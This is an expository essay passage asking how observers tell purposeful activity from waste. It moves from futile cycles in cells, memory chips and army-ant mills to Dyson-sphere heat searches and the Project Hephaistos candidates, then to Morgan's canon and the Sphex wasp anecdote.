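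Microtubules are thin hollow tubes that cells assemble from a protein called tubulin. In 1984, Tim Mitchison and Marc Kirschner discovered that individual tubes repeatedly grow and then suddenly collapse, even when conditions stay the same. Each piece of tubulin carries a small energy-rich molecule when it joins the tube. It soon splits that molecule, which makes that part of the tube unstable. Freshly added pieces form a cap at the tip that holds the tube together. If growth slows and the tip loses this cap, the tube falls apart and its pieces become available for new tubes.

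A cell uses energy to keep building tubes and breaking them down again, and stable tubes would use less. But rebuilding them helps when the cell divides and has to attach tubes to its chromosomes. Tubes grow out in many directions. The ones that meet an attachment site on a chromosome become more stable, and most of the others collapse.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cell has enough tubulin for 50 tubes and each tube has a one in a hundred chance of hitting a particular target. If the tubes were permanent, they would use up the material, and the chance that at least one would hit the target is about 39%. If they collapse and regrow ten times, the chance is over 99%. The search in real cells is not entirely random, because chemical signals around the chromosomes favour growth nearby and some tubes start from the chromosomes themselves.

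The cancer drug paclitaxel makes microtubules more stable, which offers a way to test what their collapse is for. Treated cells still have their microtubules, but these can no longer collapse, and cells that try to divide stall or share out their chromosomes wrongly.

A search like this could also explain why the egg-shaped pieces that the crew found on the second day in Lem's factory had anywhere from two to eight horns. The crew took the variation as a sign that the machinery was out of adjustment, but a process that tries out shapes until one fits would also make varied pieces and melt the failures. However, it would need something for the pieces to fit and a way to keep one that did, and the crew saw neither.

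### Memory that needs constant rewriting

Engineers have built a cycle of this kind into nearly every computer. The main memory stores each bit as the presence or absence of electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the memory has to read every row of bits and write it back before the difference becomes too small to detect. Reading also disturbs the charge, so each refresh partly destroys the stored bits before restoring them. A common standard requires the memory to refresh every row at least once every 64 milliseconds.

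A computer's main memory stores data as electric charges that leak, so the machine has to keep rewriting them. If nobody uses the computer for an hour, this rewriting may leave the memory with exactly the same data as at the start. Its function is not in dispute because the designers wrote it down. However, an observer who didn't know that the charges leak would see a machine overwriting data with identical copies.

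### Ants in a circle

Some cycles that look just as organised are useless. Army ants are nearly blind and hunt in columns, following a scent trail and adding to it as they go. If a group of foragers gets separated from the main column, they can end up following one another in a circle, called an ant mill, and may keep going until they die (Delsuc, 2003, *Army Ants Trapped by Their Evolutionary History*).

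In 1921 the naturalist William Beebe described a huge circular column of army ants in what was then British Guiana. He and his colleagues had just killed about three-quarters of a colony that had settled beside their outhouse. The next morning he found the survivors marching through the compound, in places six abreast, most of them carrying eggs or larvae. He followed the column through the undergrowth to the river and back, and found that it formed a closed loop 1,200 feet round. Beebe thought a lap took about two and a half hours, although the speeds he measured give two hours or less.

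The ants walked all day and through the night, dropping their loads as they weakened. Eventually a few exhausted ants strayed from the path, others followed their scent, and the surviving ants went off into the jungle. Anyone who had seen only one stretch of the column would have thought the colony was moving to a new nest.

The mill is a by-product of a rule that usually works. An ant follows a trail without checking where it goes, which normally gets it to food or the nest because the ants that laid the trail were travelling between them. If a group loses the main trail, the only scent left to follow may be its own. Once that path crosses itself, the rule sends the ants round again, and every lap strengthens the scent. Natural selection kept the rule because it gets ants to food and home again, and the circling played no part in that. Schneirla (1944), in *A unique case of circular milling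 in ants*, also analysed a mill in relation to ordinary trail following and compared it with the circles that caterpillars and fish make.

Biologists have changed their minds about how old this weakness is. Delsuc discusses a family tree that traced all army ants to one ancestor, but *Independent evolution of a living bridge* follows later work in which the army-ant way of life evolved separately in the Old World and the New. The mill would be a by-product in either case.

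The same pattern may be useful to another animal. *Plant–animal worms round themselves up in circular mills on the beach* studies small marine worms that need sunlight, and suggests that their circles draw in worms from the edge until they form a dense film that can catch the light. If so, small circles should have empty centres and larger ones should fill up, which is what the researchers found. This result supports their account of how the circles grow, but it doesn't yet show that circling benefits the worms.

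Machinery can also uselessly undo its own work when nobody is paying attention. Large buildings often pass air over one coil that heats it and another that cools it. If the heating valve sticks open, the cooling system compensates, and the building may heat and cool the same air for months while the rooms stay comfortable. But engineers sometimes do this on purpose to dry the air. Cooling the air makes water condense out of it, and reheating it makes it comfortable again. The air ends up drier but at its original temperature, so an observer who measured only temperature couldn't tell whether the system was drying the air or had a stuck valve.

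### Telling useful cycles from useless ones

Useful cycles of building and destruction share some features, and the most helpful ones to examine are what controls the pace and what happens when the cycle stops.

| Cycle | What changes its pace | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Creatine cycle in mouse fat | Noradrenaline, released in the cold | Mice burn less energy when stimulated |
| Breakdown of p53 | Damage to DNA | p53 builds up and harms healthy cells |
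| Collapse of microtubules | Attachment to a target | Cells stall or divide wrongly |
| Memory refresh | A timer, often set faster in hot chips | The data disappear |
| Ant mill | The number of ants and the strength of the scent | The ants can get away |
| Stuck heating valve | How far open the valve is | The energy bill falls |

Regulation alone doesn't show that a cycle is useful, because cells also regulate cycles to suppress them, as the liver does during a fast. The evidence is stronger if the cycle's pace follows a need that arises outside it. Memory chips, for example, leak charge faster when they are hot, so it makes sense to refresh them more often. The ants in the ant mill, by contrast, didn't slow down to eat. In the empty section of Lem's factory, the machinery ran at its usual pace with nothing to work on, which counts against the idea that it was responding to demand, at least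 there.

Repair can also mislead. Heavy rain nearly wiped out Beebe's circle for an hour, and when the sun came back the lines joined up again. The ants had no special way of mending the circle and were only doing what had formed it in the first place. Parts that only detect and correct damage would be better evidence. Servers, for example, have extra memory circuits that find and fix wrong bits, and nobody would pay for them if the data didn't matter.

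Where it is safe, stopping the cycle is usually the best test, but the result can be hard to interpret. Removing an enzyme also removes its other effects, so it matters whether TNAP has other jobs in fat. Another process may also compensate for the loss. Mice without working UCP1 make more use of another futile cycle, in which fat cells break fats down and rebuild them, so an experimenter who removed only UCP1 could underestimate what it normally does. Even if something clearly fails when the cycle stops, that shows only what the cycle contributes now, which on some theories of function isn't the same as what it is for.

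### The danger of always finding a function

Futile cycles do not show that everything in a cell has a use. In 1979, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin attacked adaptationism, the assumption that every trait has a use. Their example was the cathedral of San Marco in Venice, where mosaics fill the tapering spaces between the arches that hold up the dome. Any dome on rounded arches creates spaces like these, and the artists used what was there. But the pictures fit so well that a visitor might think the architect made the spaces for them.

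Gould and Lewontin accused many biologists of dividing an animal into separate traits and making up a reason for each. If the first reason failed, these biologists tried another and never took the failures as a sign that there might be no reason. A trait can also be a by-product of something else, a result of how the body grows, or an accident that spread by chance.

Defenders of adaptationism reply that looking for functions has been very productive, and the marlin's heater and the microtubules are good examples. Gould and Lewontin didn't object to looking for functions, but they wanted biologists to treat "it has no function" as a real possibility and to say what evidence would support it.

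People found heat a convincing function for the bumblebee's sugar cycle, and that explanation stayed in the textbooks although the enzymes seem far too slow to produce enough heat. Someone could now say that the cycle must exist for sensitivity instead, and if that failed, for signalling. Each suggestion might be worth testing, but none becomes more likely just because the previous one was wrong.

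We can't judge from these examples how common useful cycles are, either. Biologists write papers about a cycle when they think it does something, and they give little attention to a small leak that does nothing. They also have some reason to expect a use, because natural selection would tend to remove a leak that wasted a lot of energy over many generations. The crew in *Eden* had no such reason, since they saw no sign that anything similar had removed the faults in the factory.

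## Is waste a sign of intelligence?

Natural selection tends to reduce waste in living things, but a few people suggest that extravagance might reveal an intelligence, since only something clever and well supplied could do so much without a purpose. If they are right, a factory that melts down its products could be better evidence of a mind than one that delivers them.

### Expensive displays

In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that animals sometimes waste resources to show that they have plenty. A peacock's tail takes energy to grow and makes it harder to escape from predators, so a male that survives with a big one is probably strong. Zahavi called this the handicap principle. Many biologists doubted it until Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in 1990 in which such signals stay reliable as a population evolves.

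In the usual version of the argument, the display has to harm a weak animal more than a strong one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attracting a mate brings a benefit of 10 units, and that growing a large tail does 4 units of harm to a strong male and 12 to a weak one. The strong male gains 6 units overall by growing the tail, while the weak male would lose 2 and so does better without it. Females can then rely on a large tail as a sign of strength without testing the males' strength directly.

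Critics accept the arithmetic but not Zahavi's conclusion. Michael Lachmann, Szabolcs Számadó and Carl Bergstrom pointed out in 2001 that the signal is honest because a cheat would have to give up 12 units. The 4 units that the strong male gives up contribute nothing to this. If he gave up nothing, weak males would still lose by growing the tail. In 2020 Dustin Penn and Számadó argued that biologists had been wrong to read Grafen's model as proof of Zahavi's principle. A signal can be honest without being wasteful if, for example, an animal wears a badge of strength that takes little to produce and its rivals attack any weakling that wears one.

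Displays that take a lot of resources aren't good evidence of intelligence either, because both peacocks and people make them. At the potlatch ceremonies of the Pacific Northwest, for example, hosts gave away or destroyed valuable goods. Such a display suggests an audience whose response makes up for the resources used, in which case the display has a function and isn't waste.

### Litter by the roadside

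Arkady and Boris Strugatsky's novel *Roadside Picnic* (1972) links pointlessness to intelligence more directly. Aliens have stopped briefly on Earth, contacted nobody, and left several zones full of dangerous objects that no scientist understands. The physicist Valentine Pilman lists some definitions of intelligence, including the ability to do pointless or unnatural things, which he offers as a wry comment on how people behave. He then suggests another, that intelligence is an instinct that hasn't finished developing. On this view, a species with a fully developed instinct would always do the sensible thing, but it would die out when its world changed because it would have forgotten how to make mistakes.

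Pilman's first definition contains a serious idea, since a creature that does things for no known reason will occasionally discover a reason. But it fails as a test for intelligence, because army ants can walk in a circle until they die, and nobody takes that as a sign of intellect. Perhaps the definition should require the creature to know that the act is pointless. That would exclude the ants, but an observer can't see whether a creature knows this.

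Pilman's best-known idea is that the zones are litter. He imagines people stopping off a country road for a picnic and driving away in the morning, leaving spilled petrol, wrappers, a spark plug and somebody's lost penknife. The animals come out of hiding and wonder what it all means. In the novel, people have found uses for some of the alien objects, such as powering cars, but Pilman suspects that this is like hammering in nails with microscopes. Lem's Physicist similarly used the black object from the factory to weigh down a tent.

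Litter is a by-product, but it can still be excellent evidence of intelligence. A spark plug would be evidence because of how somebody made it, whereas a bear also leaves rubbish after a meal, so the littering itself shows nothing. The hypothesis is mainly a reason not to look for a message in the arrangement of the objects, or to assume that the visitors had any interest in whoever found them.

Scientific American's *The Origin of Technosignatures* points out that people searching for alien life in general look for signs of eating, reproducing and making waste, such as oxygen or methane in a planet's air. People who look for technosignatures, which are physical traces of technology detectable from a distance, have usually assumed intention. In the 19th century, for instance, the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss thought of carving a geometric figure into Siberia for extraterrestrials to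 see. A search for litter would only need to assume that the aliens were active.

### Heat that has to go somewhere

In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed searching for civilisations by the heat they give off. Sunlight that drives a motor or a computer ends up as heat in the machine and its surroundings, and if that heat couldn't escape, they would get hotter until it did. A civilisation that uses a lot of energy for a long time therefore has to give off a lot of heat.

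Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, keep track of this with four quantities, each measured as a fraction of the available starlight. In a steady state they must balance:

α + ε = γ + ν

The civilisation absorbs starlight (α) and may generate energy in other ways (ε). It gives off heat (γ) and may dispose of energy in some other form (ν), such as radio waves beamed into space. Unless ν is large, the heat roughly equals all the energy the civilisation uses.

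"Waste heat" is a misleading name, because every use of energy produces it, including the useful ones. Lem's factory would give off about as much heat as a productive factory using the same amount of power, since finished goods carry away little energy. Somebody measuring the heat from orbit could tell that the factory was using a lot of energy, but not whether its activity had a purpose.

Dyson reasoned that a growing civilisation might eventually surround its star with enough collectors to catch most of the light. The arrangement is now called a Dyson sphere, a term that Wright (2020), in *Dyson Spheres*, traces to the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev. It need not be a solid shell, and a swarm of separate objects would do. The size depends on the temperature of the outer surface:

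L = 4πR²σT⁴

L is the power to be radiated, R is the radius of the sphere, T is its temperature and σ is a physical constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. At 300 K, the temperature of a warm room, each square metre radiates about 459 watts. The Sun's output is 3.83 × 10²⁶ watts, so radiating it takes 8.3 × 10²³ square metres. A sphere with that area has a radius of 258 million kilometres, about 1.7 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. It would glow brightest at about 10 micrometres, in the mid-infrared, which astronomers observe best from above the atmosphere.

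Better engineers might be harder to find, because they could use the heat from one machine to run another at a lower temperature, and release it only when it was very cold. However, the area needed to radiate the heat rises steeply as the temperature falls. Going from 300 K to 150 K takes 16 times the area, but raises the share of sunlight that can do work only from about 95% to 97%, by the usual formula for a perfect engine. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014), an earlier paper in the same series, argues that builders would therefore settle on an optimal temperature, probably well above the lowest possible one.

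This kind of efficiency lowers the temperature of the waste heat without reducing the total amount. To reduce the total, a civilisation has to use less energy, and some writers expect this to happen. *The Grass of the Universe* (2024) takes up the novelist Karl Schroeder's line that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from nature. On this view, technology matures by fitting into a planet's own cycles, and it might blend in before its owners used even as much energy as the sunlight falling on their planet. This is a reasonable guess about how one civilisation might develop, but it is a weaker argument against searching for heat, because a search can succeed even if only a few civilisations use a lot of energy.

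### A hundred thousand galaxies

Early searches for Dyson spheres used the infrared satellite IRAS. Griffith and colleagues describe a search by Richard Carrigan, who examined 11,000 sources and found a few weak candidates, most of which looked like ordinary dusty stars. Jun Jugaku and Shiro Nishimura studied 365 Sun-like stars and found no nearly complete sphere around any of them.

Griffith and colleagues looked for civilisations that had spread through whole galaxies. They start from Michael Hart's argument that a species that travels between stars should soon be nearly everywhere in its galaxy, because crossing a galaxy takes a short time compared with the galaxy's age. Most galaxies should therefore be either empty or full. Building a Dyson sphere also looks much harder than travelling between stars. They estimate that humanity would need about 10¹⁷ times its present area of solar panels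 to enclose the Sun, while its most distant probes need to go only a few thousand times further to reach the distance of the nearest star.

One search used WISE, a later satellite that was about 1,000 times as sensitive as IRAS and mapped the whole sky. Its images showed about 100,000 galaxies as more than points of light. None of them could be turning more than 85% of its starlight into mid-infrared heat, and only 50 emitted enough infrared light for the figure to be above 50%.

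Those 50 are only weak candidates. One is Arp 220, a pair of merging galaxies. Dust in such places absorbs starlight and gives it off again as heat, as Dyson's machines would. The 85% limit is also not very demanding. The method could reveal a civilisation that used a few per cent of the starlight in a galaxy with almost no dust, but it could easily miss one that used a tenth of the light in a dusty galaxy.

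The search did turn up several objects new to science. According to *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023), Dyson had predicted that dusty stars would confuse the search and that infrared stars would be worth finding anyway.

### Seven stars and what lay behind them

*Project Hephaistos* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024) looked for partial Dyson spheres around about 5 million stars within 300 parsecs (roughly 1,000 light years). A partial sphere should dim its star slightly and add a glow in the mid-infrared. The search kept the roughly 320,000 stars that the WISE space telescope had detected at both 12 and 22 micrometres, and compared each with 220,745 computer models of a star with a sphere. About 11,000 stars fitted a model. A neural network removed those that seemed to be in glowing clouds of gas and dust, and other checks removed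 young stars, badly measured ones and faint detections, leaving 368.

Then they looked at the pictures of the 368 stars. In 328 of them, light from another object had blended with the star's. Another 33 stars had irregular images or lay in clouds that the network had missed. The remaining seven, labelled A to G, were all red dwarfs. Warm discs of dust around a star can glow in the infrared, but they are rare around red dwarfs. Astronomers had never seen one bright enough to account for these observations around a red dwarf that showed no signs of youth.

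An explanation appeared within weeks. Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2024), in *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates*, found radio sources close to A, B and G. They proposed that distant galaxies full of hot dust lay almost directly behind the stars. These galaxies are bright in the mid-infrared and very faint in visible light, and WISE's images are too blurred to separate them from a star a few arcseconds away. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.)

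Later work has supported them. Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, compared the exact position of each star with the centre of its infrared glow and searched older images for neighbours. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, pointed the James Webb Space Telescope at D and E and saw a galaxy about one arcsecond from each.

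| Star | Evidence for something in the background |
|---|---|
| A | A radio source nearby, which is suggestive |
| B | A radio source and a shifted infrared centre |
| C | A faint neighbour 3.6 arcseconds away |
| D | Nothing obvious in older data, but Webb found a galaxy |
| E | Marginal in older data, but Webb found a galaxy |
| F | Marginal |
| G | An active galaxy more than 5 arcseconds away |

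D is the most instructive because it had passed every check possible with the older data, even though the galaxy was there all the time. Once Webb had separated the star from the galaxy, Zackrisson and colleagues saw no sign of extra heat from the star. In *Project Hephaistos*, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) now treat background galaxies as the leading explanation for all seven stars and for three similar ones they had added, although observations to confirm this are still under way.

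In 2024, Suazo and colleagues thought chance alignments could explain only a minority of the candidates. By the earlier estimate, about 1.2 stars in every 100,000 should have a suitable galaxy within 3.25 arcseconds. Zackrisson and colleagues, who include some of the same people, explain that the 2024 calculation applied this fraction only to stars that WISE had detected at the two long wavelengths, but some of those stars may have been detected only because a galaxy behind them supplied the light. Applying the fraction to all 5 million stars gives about 60 alignments. This is probably too many, since it includes galaxies that the other checks would have caught, but a very unlikely coincidence can still be almost certain to turn up in a big enough sample.

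Explaining all seven stars would require between about 0.5 and 6 of these galaxies per square degree of sky, depending on how close to the star they must be, but the best count of distant ones gives only 0.032. That count covers galaxies brighter than those needed to explain most of the candidates. Fainter ones are probably much more common, but Zackrisson and colleagues did not try to estimate how common.

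### A message that looks like warmth

Searches for radio messages have to deal with economy in a different way. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out how much information a noisy channel can carry:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the number of bits per second, B is the range of frequencies in use, and S/N is the signal power divided by the noise power. If the signal is as strong as the noise, each hertz of bandwidth carries one bit per second. If it is 1,023 times as strong, each hertz carries ten. So the sender uses about 1,000 times the power to send ten times as much information. *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* (2016) concludes that strong signals waste energy. A sender that avoided this waste would be harder to overhear.

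An efficient message would also be hard to recognise. Any pattern in a message makes part of it predictable, and a sender who wants to save energy can leave the predictable part out. This is why a compressed computer file looks like a string of random digits. Lachmann, Newman and Moore (2004), in *The Physical Limits of Communication*, asked what happens if someone takes this as far as physics allows with a message made of light or radio waves. (Lachmann is the same scientist who criticised the handicap principle.)

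They imagine a long tube with perfectly reflecting walls, in which a sender can set up any arrangement of radiation. Each arrangement stands for one message. The sender has a fixed average amount of energy per message and wants to convey as much as possible, which means maximising

S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of sending message i. Physicists already knew the answer, because this is also the formula for entropy, the quantity that radiation maximises when it settles down at a steady temperature. The best code therefore uses the arrangements exactly as often as they would occur in a warm, empty box. If the sender opens one end of the tube, the radiation that comes out has the spectrum of a black body, an object that glows only because of its temperature. A receiver who knows the code can read it. To anyone else it is heat, and more analysis won't help, because any pattern that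 gave it away would be a sign that the code could be better.

People who repeat this result often leave out its limits. To get the full benefit, the receiver must record each photon's energy and timing, and either where it arrives or what direction it came from. Most receivers can't do that. If they can't, or if the sender is broadcasting to nobody in particular, the best spectrum is that of a black body in a one-dimensional world, which Lachmann and colleagues say is easy to tell apart from an ordinary black-body spectrum. They also call their argument a thought experiment and don't show how anyone could build such a transmitter. The theorem does mean that looking like noise is no evidence against a message, and that a sender who transmits economically enough will be hidden, but it doesn't mean that starlight might be full of messages.

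A sender who wants strangers to notice has to be wasteful, at least by the standard of information per unit of energy. A steady tone or a regular pulse carries almost no information, but it stands out. *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2021) recommends looking for energy concentrated in a very short time or a very narrow band of frequencies. Large natural sources can't produce extremely short bursts, because light from the far side arrives later than light from the near side. The atoms in a gas move about, which broadens any narrow line they emit. These are good reasons, but radio astronomers have unexpectedly recorded natural bursts lasting a few billionths of a second from a dead star in the Crab Nebula.

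Even the idea of a signal to be decoded reflects a choice among theories of communication. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) notes that people in the field nearly always have Shannon's kind of communication in mind, although one well-known survey of communication theories distinguishes seven families.

### Little green men

In 1967 Jocelyn Bell, a graduate student at Cambridge, noticed a smudge on the paper charts from a radio telescope she had helped to build. It reappeared whenever the same stars passed overhead, rather than at the same clock time, so the source was probably not on Earth. A faster recording in November showed extremely regular pulses, 1.34 seconds apart. Bell and her supervisor, Antony Hewish, knew of nothing in nature that did this, and they half-seriously labelled it LGM-1, for "little green men".

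Hewish tested the idea by looking for signs that the transmitter was on a planet circling a star, which would make the pulses bunch up and spread out as the planet moved towards the Earth and away again. He found only the effect of the Earth's own motion. In December Bell found a second pulsing source in a different part of the sky, and it seemed very unlikely that two civilisations had picked the same odd method of attracting attention at the same time. Theorists had been discussing neutron stars, the tiny, dense remains of exploded stars, since the 1930s. Within about a year most astronomers agreed that the pulses came from spinning neutron stars whose beams sweep past the Earth.

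### A star that dimmed

The Kepler space telescope watched more than 150,000 stars for the slight dimming caused when a planet passes in front. Volunteers noticed in its data that one star, KIC 8462852, had dimmed irregularly, once by about 15% and once by about 22%. A planet the size of Jupiter would have blocked less than 1% of its light. In 2015 Tabetha Boyajian and colleagues suggested a swarm of comets. Jason Wright and others pointed out that a swarm of giant artificial structures could also cause irregular dips, and newspapers worldwide repeated the idea.

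This suggestion could also be tested. Radio searches found no transmissions, and infrared observations found none of the extra heat that a large structure should shed. When the dips returned in 2017, astronomers were watching in several colours and saw the star lose more blue light than red. Very fine dust has this effect, whereas a solid panel blocks all colours equally. Nobody has settled where the dust comes from, but the dips no longer suggest engineering.

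### A comet from elsewhere

On 1 July 2025, a telescope in Chile detected an object moving too fast to be bound by the Sun's gravity. The object, 3I/ATLAS, was the third known interstellar visitor to the solar system. The Harvard astronomer Avi Loeb argued that it might be technological and listed features he found suspicious. Its path lay within about 5 degrees of the plane of the planets' orbits, and it had a plume pointing towards the Sun. Its gas contained far more carbon dioxide than water, and early measurements showed nickel but no iron.

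Most of these have ordinary explanations, though some are less complete than others. Heavy grains leaving the sunlit side of a comet can form a plume pointing towards the Sun. Later measurements found iron as well as nickel. An unusual mixture of ices might reflect where the comet formed or how long cosmic rays had been striking it. In November 2025 NASA scientists said that it was a comet. The following month, as it passed closest to the Earth, the Breakthrough Listen project used the Green Bank Telescope to search it for artificial radio signals. The project found none, although the search should have been able to detect a transmitter weaker than a mobile phone.

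The orbit is weaker evidence than it looks, because many other features could also have seemed odd. An object arriving from a random direction has about a 0.4% chance of an orbit within 5 degrees of the planets' plane, counting both directions of travel. But Loeb chose this feature after seeing it. If there were 100 unrelated features that might have drawn comment, each with the same small chance, about 32% of natural comets would have at least one. The number 100 is invented, and nobody knows the right one. The seven stars of Project Hephaistos had a similar problem, but there the many chances for a coincidence came from the number of stars searched.

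### What an unexplained signal is worth

These cases suggest that an unexplained signal is weak evidence for a mind if people have not yet explored its possible natural causes. Under Bayes' rule, a signal supports a mind only to the extent that it would be more surprising without one. An observer has to know what nature does in that area to judge how surprising the signal would be without a mind. Peter Vickers and colleagues made a similar argument in 2023 about claims to have found alien life. They drew on what the philosopher Kyle Stanford calls the problem of unconceived alternatives, which is that scientists have often ruled out every explanation they could think of and missed the right one.

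The rule works well for the pulsar. Hardly anyone had surveyed the sky for radio sources that changed within a second, so nobody could say what was normal. It works even better for 3I/ATLAS, because the two earlier interstellar objects are too few to show what an ordinary one looks like. It also fits the Hephaistos stars, where the natural cause was a kind of galaxy that astronomers had not counted at the relevant brightness.

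The rule would have given little guidance on KIC 8462852, which really was exceptional among the many stars astronomers had watched in the same way. The main evidence was the colour of its dips in brightness.

These cases don't prove the rule, because somebody who answered "it's natural" every time, without looking at any evidence, would also have got them right. To find out how often the rule misses a real alien, we would need cases that involved one.

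The main objection to ruling out natural causes first is that nobody ever finishes exploring them. A determined sceptic can always appeal to an undiscovered one, and a real signal could sit in the archives for decades as an oddity. Lane (2025), in *The extraterrestrial hypothesis*, makes a related complaint about how people treat claims that an alien civilisation is active on Earth. He argues that such a claim contradicts no well-tested science and is not highly improbable, so ordinary evidence should be enough to get it a hearing, rather than the extraordinary evidence people often demand. He adds that most strange sightings turn out to be natural, but this doesn't settle the unexplained ones.

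Lane is right that a taboo is a poor substitute for an argument. But much of his case depends on "not highly improbable", a judgement he bases on a long chain of claims about how easily life and technology arise. His hypothesis that the visitors collect information while concealing themselves could explain an empty sky as easily as a strange light, so seeing the light does little to support it. The suggestions about LGM-1 and KIC 8462852 were more useful because observations could prove them wrong.

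The rule also concerns how much to believe, not whether to keep looking. Wright agrees with Dyson that a search for waste heat is unlikely to prove anything by itself, but adds that the oddities it finds make good targets for other searches. The objection is strongest if there are always more unexplored natural explanations, but these can run out gradually. If Webb had found that the heat around star D came from the star's own position, and that its spectrum showed no trace of dust, an unknown natural cause would still have been possible, but the known ones would have been harder to defend, and a sceptic would have had to become less confident. A civilisation that used very little energy, or one whose messages looked like heat, would go unnoticed under any rule, because there would be no oddity to explain.

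## How have human standards misled observers of animals and other peoples?

Astronomers have never been able to check a guess about an alien signal by asking the aliens, but people who study animals or other human societies have often been able to check theirs, and many turned out to be wrong. Some observers credited an animal with human thoughts it probably didn't have. Others missed a mind or a purpose because it was unlike their own.

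### A chronometer among the clocks

The British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan, in *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894), imagines an intelligent chronometer that studies other timepieces but can't open them. It knows only its own works, so it would attribute the movement of every hand to a mainspring and a balance wheel, and would never think of a falling weight or a pendulum. Morgan thought people face much the same problem in studying animals, because the only mind anyone knows directly is their own.

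His most famous rule, now called Morgan's canon, limits how much of that mind an observer may attribute to an animal. The rule is that nobody should explain an action by a higher mental process if one lower on the scale of mental evolution could fairly explain it. Morgan's fox terrier, for example, could let himself out by lifting the latch of a gate with his head. Morgan had seen him lift it by accident at first and get better with practice, so there was no need to suppose that the dog understood latches, though a visitor might have thought so.

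Thomas (1998), in *Lloyd Morgan's Canon*, calls Morgan's canon perhaps the most misrepresented statement in the history of the field. Many people read it as advice to prefer the simplest explanation, but Morgan conceded that it often seems simpler to say that an animal reasons as we do, and replied that simplicity is no guarantee of truth. A sudden crack in the ground would be a simpler explanation of the Grand Canyon than ages of erosion. He argued that higher mental processes evolved from lower ones, so a given animal may lack them, and somebody has to show that it has them. He allowed an exception where independent evidence already shows that the animal has the higher process. Curry, in *Morgan's Quaker gun and the species of belief*, says people have also often misread the canon as a ban on mental explanations.

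Morgan's canon depends on a scale with human beings at the top, and he applied a similar scale to people. He warned readers how hard it was to interpret the actions of Māori or Aboriginal Australians, which seemed "so strange and meaningless" to Europeans, but he also assumed that such peoples were less reflective than his own. An alien factory might not belong anywhere on this scale.

### Forty crickets

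A female *Sphex* wasp digs a burrow and stocks it with paralysed crickets for her young to eat. She leaves each cricket at the entrance, goes in alone, then comes back out and drags it inside. In a story that generations of philosophers and computer scientists have repeated, an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while the wasp is below. She brings it back to the entrance and goes in alone again. The experimenter does this forty times, and the wasp never drags the cricket straight in. The writer Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical, and Daniel Dennett used the story for thirty years.

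In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) went back to the original observations behind what looks like a perfect case for Morgan's canon. The French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published the test in 1879, moved one wasp's cricket forty times. But when he tried the test on another colony of the same species, wasps began to drag the cricket straight in after two or three attempts. Fabre believed that God had fixed each species' instincts, and he treated these wasps as exceptions.

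| Who moved the prey | Which wasps | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre, 1879 | Several colonies of *Sphex* | One wasp repeated the visit 40 times, but most of another colony soon stopped |
| George and Elizabeth Peckham, about 1900 | One American *Sphex* | She stopped after four to seven repeats |
| Gerard Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to 20 repeats, then the wasps changed their routine |
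| Walter Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | No more than three or four repeats |
| Jane Brockmann, 1985 | 31 American *Sphex* | 12 repeated the visit all 15 times, and 10 broke off earlier |

(Of Brockmann's other nine wasps, five gave up looking for the prey and four didn't finish for other reasons.)

A popular science book of 1931 reported both Fabre's forty trials and the Peckhams' different result. The engineer Dean Wooldridge appears to have taken the story from it for his 1963 book about the brain, but he left out the Peckhams' result. He also left out Fabre's name, which made the story harder to check, and later writers copied his version.

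The repeated visit may also be useful. Brockmann thought that prey easily gets stuck if a wasp pulls it in backwards, and that wasps repeat the whole procedure in response. Teschner noticed that some wasps go in partly to turn round. A wasp that repeats her visit may be responding sensibly to an experimenter who keeps undoing her work, whereas Lem's factory undoes its own.

Baerends also found good evidence of flexibility in a related wasp. The female looks after several nests at once. She inspects each one and brings more or fewer caterpillars depending on how much food is left and how far the grub has grown. One inspection can affect what she does the next day. This behaviour makes a less striking story than her reaction to a stolen caterpillar, but it is more revealing.

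Keijzer offers two hypotheses for why people kept repeating the anecdote. The first is that it suits both people who think humans are quite unlike animals and people who think humans are complicated machines. The second is that people may stop seeing something as an agent once somebody else controls it, as the experimenter seems to control the wasp. The story is partly true, since 12 of Brockmann's wasps never broke the loop in 15 trials. The mistake was to take one wasp's behaviour as typical of all *Sphex*, and sometimes of all insects.

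How much blame Morgan's canon deserves depends on how people read it. If a higher and a lower process would both explain some behaviour, the cautious reading is to leave the question open. Many psychologists instead take the lower one as true until somebody proves otherwise, which makes it easy to stop testing a mechanical explanation too soon. Practice may be improving, since *Morgan's ghosts* (2025), an editorial about a recent survey of researchers, reports that they still value the canon but apply it less dogmatically. It also mentions that Morgan himself later marvelled at a digger wasp that used a pebble as a hammer to pack the earth over her burrow.

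### Refusing to see a likeness

In 1996 a three-year-old boy fell about six metres into the gorilla enclosure at Brookfield Zoo, near Chicago. A gorilla called Binti Jua picked him up, patted his back and carried him to a door. Politicians praised her compassion. Some scientists pointed out that people had raised her and had used a stuffed toy to teach her to mother an infant, so she might simply have been confused.

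de Waal (1997), in *Are we in anthropodenial?*, objects that nobody would look for such an explanation if a man rescued a dog from the road, even if he had grown up around kennels. He calls the refusal to see human-like features in animals, or animal-like features in humans, "anthropodenial". Binti Jua had her own infant on her back at the time, and he doubts that she mistook a blond boy in a red T-shirt for a gorilla.

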